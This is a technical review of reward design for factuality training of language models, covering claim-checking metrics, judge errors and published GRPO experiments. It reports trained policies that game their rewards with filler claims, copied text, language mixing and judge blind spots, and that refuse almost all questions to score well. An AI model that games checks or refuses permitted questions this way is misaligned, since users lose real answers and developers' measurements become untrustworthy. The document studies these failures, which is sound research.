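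Splitting an answer into claims is hard. SAFE (2024) extended the approach to other topics and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It starts from FActScore's extraction prompt, rewrites vague claims to make sense alone, and discards claims it rates as irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number". It also split a remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so one remark could count four times in the score.

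VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, skipping opinions, advice and fiction. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." The program uses neighboring sentences to replace pronouns with names. In 360 comparisons with SAFE, human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims 93% of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying language model.

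VeriScore searches Google for each claim and collects the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A language model then labels the claim as supported only if the results back every part of it. When people checked 320 claims against search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, often because the results didn't mention part of the claim. VeriScore combines the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

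A developer can instead penalize only contradictions. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. Song and colleagues' sample contained 144 unsupported claims. This rule would catch the 9 that were contradicted and perhaps 7 more on which the search results conflicted. It does not penalize true details that a search fails to confirm, but it also misses made-up details that are too obscure for any web page to contradict.

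### FACTS Grounding and evasive answers

When a question comes with a document, the judge can use that document as evidence and needs no search. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* uses this approach on 1,719 requests, each about a document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. With some of the judge prompts, the judge labels each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing evidence, as with a greeting.

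A model could pass this test by saying almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges", which the document supports but which doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request. They mark an answer that doesn't as "ineligible", and it counts as inaccurate. In the original version, all three judges had to agree that an answer was ineligible, so the filter caught only the worst cases. The filter lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and reversed the order of the top two.

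The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, is part of a larger set of tests that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December. Cheng and colleagues kept the original requests but revised the judge prompt and replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates, and ineligible answers still count as inaccurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in the published results, at 74.2%.

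The four evaluations differ in what they check and how they score it:

| Evaluation | What it checks | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every atomic fact | Wikipedia | Precision |
| SAFE | Atomic facts, rewritten and filtered | Google Search | F1@K |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only | Google Search | F1@K |
| FACTS Grounding | The whole answer | Supplied document | Pass or fail |

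### What each formula teaches

Suppose a policy gives three answers to the same question. Answer A makes ten claims, nine of them supported. Answer B makes three claims, all supported. Answer C is a refusal and makes no claims. Let S be the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The usual formulas give very different rewards.

| Formula | A: 9 of 10 | B: 3 of 3 | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
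| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision, S/T | 0.90 | 1.00 | undefined |
| S/(1 + T) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0 |
| F1@K, with K = 10 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, a single false claim reduces the reward to zero however long the answer is, whereas under token F1 hundreds of matching words can hide the error. But each additional claim is another chance to fail, so the reward encourages caution. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the average reward is 0.60 for a ten-claim answer, 0.86 for a three-claim answer and 1 for a refusal. An answer with one false claim also gets the same reward as an answer with ten, so a GRPO group in which every answer contains an error provides no learning signal.

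Precision gives partial credit but doesn't measure how much the answer says. Adding a claim raises the expected precision only if the claim's chance of being supported is above the current precision. The policy therefore gets the highest expected precision by stating only the claims most likely to be supported. A refusal has a precision of 0/0. An evaluation can leave refusals out of the average, as Min and colleagues do, though they point out that a model can raise its score by refusing often or by stating fewer facts. Training needs a reward for every answer, so it has to assign refusals a value.

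Adding 1 to the denominator solves that problem by giving refusals a reward of zero. As Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, it also favors the answer with more claims when precision is equal. An answer whose claims are all supported earns 0.50 with one claim, 0.75 with three and 0.91 with ten. Going from ten claims to twenty adds only 0.04. An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above the current score, which is 75% for B.

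F1@K pushes hardest for length. Until the answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

This score has the same form as token F1, with K in place of the reference length. An extra claim therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Adding a claim with only a 24% chance would raise B's expected score, so the policy learns to guess. Once the answer has K supported claims, only precision affects the score. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims per answer, so using it as a reward would push a policy whose answers have fewer claims than that to add doubtful ones.

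In a GRPO group of these three answers, A gets an advantage of −1.15 under all-or-nothing, +0.65 under S/(1 + T) and +0.99 under F1@K. The judge's labels are the same each time, but the first formula makes A, the most informative answer, less likely, while the other two make it more likely. None of the formulas depends on the question, so a supported claim about another subject would count as much as a relevant one.

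### An all-or-nothing reward in training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, turned FACTS Grounding's pass-or-fail rule into a training reward. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, two small models that reason at length before answering, using a version of GRPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

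Some of the long questions came with a web text of 32,000 to 80,000 characters. For others, the policy had to answer from memory, while the judge had access to web pages that the policy did not. The researchers also mixed in short questions, some unanswerable, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for "I don't know", 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a badly formatted one.

The reward for a long answer was

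reward = f − 0.2 · p_format − 0.2 · p_density

where f is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. The format penalty, p_format, is 1 for garbled or repetitive text and 0 for clean text. The density penalty, p_density, is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some additional relevant information and 0 for a rich, comprehensive one. GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight OpenAI model, judged all three. Its prompt uses the same four sentence labels as FACTS Grounding.

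The density penalty is meant to prevent very short answers, but it is small compared with the risk of an error. A very short answer scores 0.8 if it is fully supported. A detailed answer scores 1 if every claim passes and 0 if any claim fails. If a policy is certain that the short answer is supported, the detailed answer has a higher expected score only if the chance that all its claims pass is above 80%. With ten claims, each needs about a 98% chance of passing. A refusal makes no claims that could fail, so it probably also scores about 0.8.

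The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. In one version of the training, the judge graded only the answer. In the other, the model also had to summarize its reasoning, and the judge graded the summary.

| Benchmark | Training | Answers fully supported | Claims supported | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | None | 47.1% | 83.6% | 8.5 |
| | Answer graded | 82.4% | 92.6% | 4.5 |
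| | Summary graded | 79.4% | 93.1% | 4.2 |
| FActScore | None | 5.0% | 28.7% | 16.6 |
| | Answer graded | 44.0% | 52.2% | 5.2 |
| | Summary graded | 44.2% | 75.7% | 8.0 |
| LongFact | None | 38.0% | 89.9% | 22.6 |
| | Answer graded | 74.7% | 96.2% | 11.2 |
| | Summary graded | 73.0% | 97.3% | 14.7 |

On FACTS Grounding, the share of fully supported answers rose from 47.1% to about 80%, but the answers contained half as many claims. When the judge graded only the answer, the number of supported claims per answer (the product of the last two columns) fell from 7.1 to 4.2. Unsupported claims fell from 1.4 to 0.3, so training removed nearly three supported claims for every unsupported one.

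Shorter answers may explain more than half of the improvement. If every claim has the same independent chance of passing, a 47.1% pass rate for answers with 8.5 claims means each claim passes about 92% of the time. At that rate, answers with 4.5 claims would pass 67% of the time without any gain in accuracy. The remaining 15 points would come from better claims. This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

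The same judge both provided the training reward and graded the FACTS Grounding test, so the policy may have adapted to how that judge grades. Gains were also large on the other two benchmarks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded with access to web search. On FActScore's biographies, training with the graded summary raised the number of supported claims per answer from about 4.8 to 6.1, while unsupported claims fell from about 12 to 2.

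Refusals account for much of the rise in fully supported biographies. The researchers read the answers and found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the requests and MiMo about 20%. Their scoring counts an answer with no claims as correct. If all of Qwen's refusals counted, only about 14 of its 44 percentage points came from actual biographies. That means about one in five of the biographies it attempted was fully supported, which is still better than the untrained model's 5%.

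Wang, Yang and colleagues used only short questions to train their models to refuse, and believe the habit spread to long ones. The models learned to refuse quickly. On short trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, before its accuracy rose much. Refusing could also depend entirely on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out that instruction, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions.

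### Whether to grade the reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried having the judge check every claim in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This took a lot of computation. It improved results on FACTS Grounding but worsened them on LongFact. They suspect that the judge treated tentative steps as false claims even when the model later corrected them. A model trained this way could learn to stop considering possibilities that might be wrong.

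They chose the graded summary as a compromise, but their final results don't clearly favor it. Grading only the answer produced more fully supported answers on FACTS Grounding for both models. On LongFact, the summary was better for MiMo and slightly worse for Qwen.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards factual reasoning directly by adding the average factuality score of the reasoning steps to a rule-based score for the final answer. The training questions require several linked facts. When most attempts fail, a reward for the answer alone gives the policy little to learn from, but the step scores still provide feedback.

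### Attempts to keep the answers long

The all-or-nothing rule only partly explains the brevity. When Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced f with precision, the share of claims that are supported, the accuracy of individual claims improved slightly, but whole answers benefited little. This fits the arithmetic above, since rewarding precision also favors leaving out doubtful claims.

They then tested two alternatives to the density penalty. One gave a bonus when a judge rated the new answer more informative than the starting model's. It didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims, possibly because the starting model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge rated short, accurate ones higher. The other compared the number of claims, supported or not, with the number in the starting model's answer, so the policy also got credit for false claims. It made answers longer but led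 to the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks.

### Adding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025; ICML 2026) around the ways a policy could exploit precision. They note that one correct fact has the same precision as fifty correct facts and is much easier to produce. If the reward also counts detail, a model could still exploit it by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question.

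Something close to this happened in an early experiment. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

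The second term rewards supported claims, with each additional claim adding less. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The judge's prompt sets general quality and relevance as the criteria. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the relevance term can reverse the order of A and B. If the judge prefers B but not A to the starting model's answer, B scores 0.85 and A scores 0.82.

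Speed was another obstacle, since VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues ran its searches and language-model calls in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds. The Llama 3.3 70B models that extracted and checked the claims ran on 32 graphics processors, the same number used to train the policy. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also aimed to make VeriScore faster. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training starts. Its reward penalizes overlong answers, while Wang, Yang and colleagues penalize answers that say too little.

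Chen and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B with supervised learning on the model's own most precise answers to 3,000 questions. They then ran GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, sampling four answers for each and not dividing the advantages by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

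| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
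| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main published model's reward combines precision and relevance and gives no weight to detail. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the starting model's, it made 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o preferred its answers 54.4% of the time. Supervised training alone raised precision by 10.9 points but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter.

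Chen and colleagues write that a policy rewarded only for factuality learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. In the table, the precision reward did lower the total from 45.6 claims per answer to 40.1, but only the number of unsupported claims fell, while the number of supported ones rose. The win rate also fell. Judged only by precision and supported claims, the model trained with the added detail term would have looked best. It had the highest precision but the lowest win rate, because it included more true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

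The detail term itself does not easily explain a change that large. With λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Chen and colleagues report one result per setting, so chance may account for part of the difference. The effect of the relevance term is more convincing, since adding it raised the win rate by 11 points without the detail term and by 15 points with it.

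The gains also varied between benchmarks, and a large improvement in the claim scores didn't always produce answers that GPT-4o preferred. On Factory, a set of deliberately hard questions, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but the win rate was only 47.1%. On LongFact, precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4% with almost no change in the number of supported claims, and the win rate was 65.2%.

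For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore, which extracts and verifies claims with different models from those used in training. For the comparisons, they replaced the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B used in training with GPT-4o. The gains are therefore less likely to depend on one judge's errors. However, no human checked the answers, and Amatya and colleagues failed to reproduce the gains with about a tenth of the training.

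## How policies exploit claim checking: short answers, refusals and filler

A policy can exploit claim checking even if the judge labels every claim correctly, because factual precision doesn't account for repetition, relevance or omissions. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and has perfect precision. Policies have raised rewards based on claim checking by saying less, refusing to answer, and adding filler claims, which the evidence supports but which don't address the question.

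### Five methods, one starting model

Amatya and colleagues found all three behaviors when they reproduced five published methods for making models more factual. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results with the untrained model. VeriScore graded the long answers, and a second language model then marked which claims were relevant to the request. The table shows the results for 490 biographies. Amatya and colleagues call the method of Chen and colleagues FactGRPO.

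| Method | What training favors | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | Answers with high factual precision | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | Answers with high F1@100, and supported sentences | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals and factual reasoning | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
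| FactGRPO | Precision, with a small bonus for relevance | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, and refusals when the model lacks the knowledge | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method made the model substantially more factual. FAITH had the highest precision only because its biographies contained almost nothing. The only other significant gain was in F1@K on biographies after the relevance filter, where FactGRPO scored 0.017 higher than the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the untrained model answered 41.6% correctly, FactGRPO 23.1% and FAITH 17.0%.

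Amatya and colleagues also tried to reproduce each method's published results in its original setup, but did not fully succeed with any method. FLAME, for example, still improved factuality, but users would notice a loss of helpfulness that the original paper had denied. In a test of general helpfulness, a judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper.

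The study can't show how well the methods work with full training. The common comparison trained only small sets of added weights, called adapters, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each method had one run. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, so Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one. Its average reward hardly rose.

The choice of evaluation affected the scores more than the choice of method did. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. Changing K, the number of claims expected in an answer, could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers. Using a different judge changed up to a third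 of the labels on TruthfulQA, although the large losses remained.

Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision scores are therefore probably too low, if anything.

### Short answers

FAITH is the extreme case of saying less. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The answers were already that short after the supervised stage, which trains on short answers to trivia questions, so reinforcement learning didn't cause the drop. The reward then gave the policy no reason to write more. An answer passes if it contains the reference or is contained in it, so an incomplete answer can pass.

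The scoring of answers that contain no checkable claims can greatly affect a method's measured precision. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions, most of FAITH's answers were of this kind. Amatya and colleagues gave those answers a precision of zero, and FAITH scored 10.1%. Leaving them out of the average raised its score to 78.1%, higher than any other method's.

Shorter answers are not always worse. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, training with the no-contradiction reward cut the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong or unsupported. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness in which a judge compares answers, hardly changed (54.7 before training and 53.9 after).

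That result depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors and did worse on AlpacaEval. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

### Refusals

KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a policy's best guess is right with probability p, guessing gives an average reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Under this part of the reward, the policy therefore does better to refuse whenever p is below 2/3, which is the case for almost every hard trivia question.

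In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the training questions. In a fifth run, which combined an initial supervised stage with a lower learning rate, refusals stayed at about 0.2%. Neither change alone was enough to prevent the refusals. The supervised stage probably helped by making refusals too rare for GRPO to reinforce.

The released KnowRL model shows how refusals can improve a published score. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7%, which matches the reported gain, but this score excludes refusals. The model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

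A developer might hope to choose rewards that make a policy refuse only the questions it can't answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics with a small Qwen model. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer cost λ, so answering pays if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

At the model's overall accuracy, answering and refusing had the same expected reward when the penalty λ was 2.34. Below that penalty, the policy still answered most of the problems on which its success rate was too low to justify answering. At four times that penalty, it refused even problems it had always solved before training. It did better at 1.25 times 2.34, where it refused 11% of the problems it had often failed and 1% of the others. The policy had learned a general tendency to answer or refuse, with only a limited ability to tell which problems it was likely to fail.

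The useful range of rewards for saying "I don't know" can be narrow, and it differs between models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. Granite 3.3 2B almost never said "I don't know" when the reward for it was −0.5, and always said it when the reward was +0.3. At +0.3, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 41.0% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce wrong answers, mainly because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

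A policy can also learn to refuse mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The policy in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia test. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt told it to guess, it did as well as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. Refusing earned as high a reward as answering correctly, so by the arithmetic above, refusing every question should have been the safest choice. The paper attributes the selective refusals to the drift penalty, which is lower when the policy keeps its correct answers than when it replaces them.

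### Filler claims

The main term in FactGRPO's reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. If a policy adds f filler claims that are certain to pass, the term becomes

(S + f)/(1 + T + f)

which gets closer to 1 as f grows. A biography with 12 supported claims out of 28, about the untrained model's average, scores 0.41. Ten filler claims raise that to 0.56, and thirty raise it to 0.71, even though the reader learns nothing more about the person.

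Filler raises the reward most when the policy has no information about the subject. One FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. Its output was a statement that it had no information about him, followed by the fact that garden designers consider climate and soil and a list of famous ones. The same model's output for a humorist called Shaolin was a description of the Shaolin Temple. These answers scored 0.93 and 0.84, while a plain refusal would have scored 0.

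The model in these examples trained without the relevance term, but the term is too small to change the outcome. It adds at most 0.1, so the average biography above would score 0.51 even if the judge preferred it to the starting model's answer. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the term included and found no measurable benefit. In both runs, biographies with more filler earned higher rewards.

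This shows that the reward favors filler, but not that training increased it. Every trained model except FAITH put filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The untrained model lost 6.8 and 12.7 points, so it wrote a lot of filler too. FactGRPO lost less than the untrained model on biographies (4.1 points) and more on Alpaca-Fact (15.3). The filter also overstates the amount of filler, since people who labeled a sample by hand agreed with only 55% of its decisions to call a claim irrelevant.

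Longer training runs provide better evidence that policies learn to write filler. One example is the drop in win rate when Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and detail but not relevance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a similar result with VeriScore as the reward. The share of wrong or unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the AlpacaEval score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The researchers found that the policy added irrelevant facts and replaced informative details with trivially true statements.

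Rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict also led the policy to produce less relevant facts. Changing what counts as a correct claim doesn't help if the formula still gives every correct claim the same credit.

### One penalty after another

A developer can add a penalty for each exploit as it appears. Zhu, Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group did this in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026). They based part of their reward on HHEM, a detector that checks whether a document fully supports a summary of it. The policy exploited the first three versions of the reward, but not the fourth.

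| Version | Reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector score | Copied text from the prompt word for word |
| 2 | Added a penalty for shared n-grams | Mixed Chinese and English |
| 3 | Added a penalty for mixing languages | Repeated the same sentence patterns |
| 4 | Added a penalty for repetition | No further exploit reported |

The detector was right to mark copied text as supported, since a document always supports its own words. To discourage copying, the researchers had to use word overlap again, as a penalty. Switching languages then probably worked because it broke up the matching n-grams without changing the meaning.

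The final 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for the model it was built on, and its average score on general benchmarks fell by only about half a point. But the same detector produced both the training reward and the measured hallucination rate, so some of the improvement may come from exploits that nobody noticed. In a blind comparison on real customer questions, a larger version of Zhu and colleagues' model gave factual answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a general model fine-tuned on the same business data. That comparison tests their whole training program, not just the detector.

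### Precision against coverage

Penalties discourage particular bad answers, but they don't specify what a good answer should contain. After their all-or-nothing reward had roughly halved the number of claims per answer on some tests, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a rubric for each question. The rubric lists the points that a useful answer must cover and some optional ones. Two language models drafted it, and a third merged the drafts. The coverage score C is

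C = 0.8 × (required points covered / required points)

until the answer covers all the required points. Optional points can then add up to 0.2.

The researchers compared five rewards on the same 4,000 prompts. G is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer and 0 otherwise. F is the number of supported sentences, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores on four tests of grounding and factuality, and its win rate against a fixed opponent in creative writing, which wasn't part of the training.

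| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| G | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1W | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| C | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

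Rewarding only grounding nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but made the answers less detailed and halved the wins in creative writing. Rewarding only coverage made the answers longer and increased their coverage, but fewer than one in ten was fully supported. The averages overstate how much the grounding reward reduced coverage, because all five trained models, including the one trained only for coverage, covered almost nothing when they wrote biographies from memory. On FACTS Grounding, which supplies a document, the grounding reward lowered coverage from about 60% to 43% and claims per answer from 9.5 to 4.6.

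The problem of short answers would probably have been worse without a fixed penalty for any answer too short to judge. The researchers added the penalty after early runs with the grounding reward, in which a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, began to write much shorter answers within a few training steps.

Wang and colleagues favor the three-part mixture because it was the only reward that improved both models on grounding and on the tasks outside the training data. But the best choice depends on the use. On the second model, the equal mixture of G and C raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 49.9% and coverage from 36.4% to 45.7%. The three-part mixture had about the same coverage and fewer fully supported answers, but did better in creative writing.

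The mixtures still contain an all-or-nothing term, which limits how well they can control errors. Suppose a rubric has ten required points. Under the three-part mixture, covering one more point adds 0.4 × 0.8/10 = 0.032 to the reward. If the rest of the answer is fully supported, an unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.5, so the policy should add the point only if the sentence has about a 94% chance of being supported. Once the answer contains one unsupported sentence, G is already 0 and more errors don't lower the reward further, so the policy does best to cover every remaining point, however doubtful.

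Grading each sentence separately avoids this. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines rubric coverage with a form of precision that counts a sentence only if it is correct and necessary. Each rubric point provides one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, and a sentence is necessary if it collects enough credit. Repeating a point in ten sentences therefore gives each one only a tenth of a unit, and filler gets none. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so a high value for one can't make up for a very low one for the other.

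When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on medical questions with coverage as the only reward, a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's 10.6% of the time. With the combined reward, this rose to 68.0%, with similar coverage and much shorter answers. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, it rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The judge was GPT-5.4, so these results don't show whether doctors or patients would agree. The least reliable part of the grading was deciding which sentences are necessary, where the models considered as training judges agreed only moderately with stronger models.

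Even with perfect labels and no filler, a developer has to trade precision against coverage. Suppose a policy could make ten relevant claims, whose chances of being supported fall from 95% to 50% in five-point steps. Rewarding precision makes it stop after the first claim. S/(1 + T) makes it stop after five, where it averages 85% precision and 4.25 supported claims. F1@K with K = 10 makes it state all ten, which lowers average precision to 72.5% but raises the average number of supported claims to 7.25. The formula determines where the policy stops on this list, but to raise precision and coverage together, the policy has to find better evidence for its doubtful claims or get better at telling which of them are true.

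## Where judges err, and how training finds the errors

The calculations above assume that the judge labels every answer correctly, but real judges make mistakes. A policy can learn to produce more of the kinds of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers of a given kind that it accepts as correct, can therefore matter more in training than its overall accuracy.

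### Unsupported text

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, measured how often judges miss text that a source doesn't support. They used RAGTruth, a collection of language-model summaries, answers and data descriptions in which people marked the unsupported passages. Each judge decided whether an answer contained any such passage.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers it accepted | Share of its flags that people agreed with | F1 |
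|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 45.0% | 61.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.8% | 54.8% | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 55.7% | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2% | 60.5% | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | about 69% | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a judge | 28.4% | 85.9% | 78.1 |

The paper lists 60.9% in the third column for the untrained Qwen3-4B, which is inconsistent with the model's other two scores. The table here instead gives the value implied by those two scores.

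A developer who chose the judge with the highest F1 would get the one that accepts the most ungrounded answers. The larger models instead flag too many answers as ungrounded. GPT-4o flagged 1.67 times as many answers as people did, and on question answering people agreed with only a third of its flags.

Some of those false alarms may be real hallucinations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rechecked 2,675 RAGTruth answers in *RT4CHART* and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original annotators had. An earlier check of 408 answers had raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. GPT-4o didn't necessarily flag the same answers as the new annotators, but its precision is probably higher than the table shows. The trained judge learned from RAGTruth's original labels, so it may have learned to miss the hallucinations that the original annotators missed.

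Yu, Jiang and colleagues then used the trained judge to compute the reward. An answer earned 1 if the judge marked no passage, and otherwise lost points in proportion to the length of the marked text. In their method, HARPO, a second reward, for good writing, counted only if the judge marked nothing.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Summaries judged ungrounded | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3% | 17.0 |
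| Grounding only | 0.7% | 9.7 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 43.4 |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 28.8 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5 |

HARPO also began with mostly writing tasks and gradually shifted to grounding tasks. When the researchers mixed the tasks at random instead, the judge found 4.1% of the summaries ungrounded, no better than with a simple average of the two rewards. The order of the tasks may therefore explain more of the result than the condition on the writing reward does, though each setting had only one run.

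The judge that gave the rewards also measured the results, and on RAGTruth it had missed 39% of the ungrounded summaries. If it missed the same share here and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 1.1% ungrounded summaries would mean a real rate of about 1.8%. The real rate could be higher, because training discourages only the errors that the judge detects, and an ungrounded summary that it misses qualifies for the writing reward.

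Judges are worse at noticing missing evidence than at noticing a contradiction, and a policy that invents plausible details produces claims that lack evidence. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test on legal claims, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the evidence refuted and 15.4% of those with no evidence. Llama 3.3 70B classified 81% of all claims correctly but accepted 48.8% of those without evidence. The same model checked the claims in FactGRPO's training, though with different prompts and search results.

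Tests with artificial errors can make a detector look better than it is. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on errors a model wrote on request, but only 66% to 69% on errors models made on their own. A simple prompted judge did about as well as specialized detectors on natural errors, but all had much room for improvement.

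Newer models can be more accurate. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with two people who checked claims from AI search answers. The models agreed with one person on 90% to 95% of 101 claims, and with the other on 80% to 90% of a different 102. Gemini missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that the first person found, and GPT-5.2 missed one.

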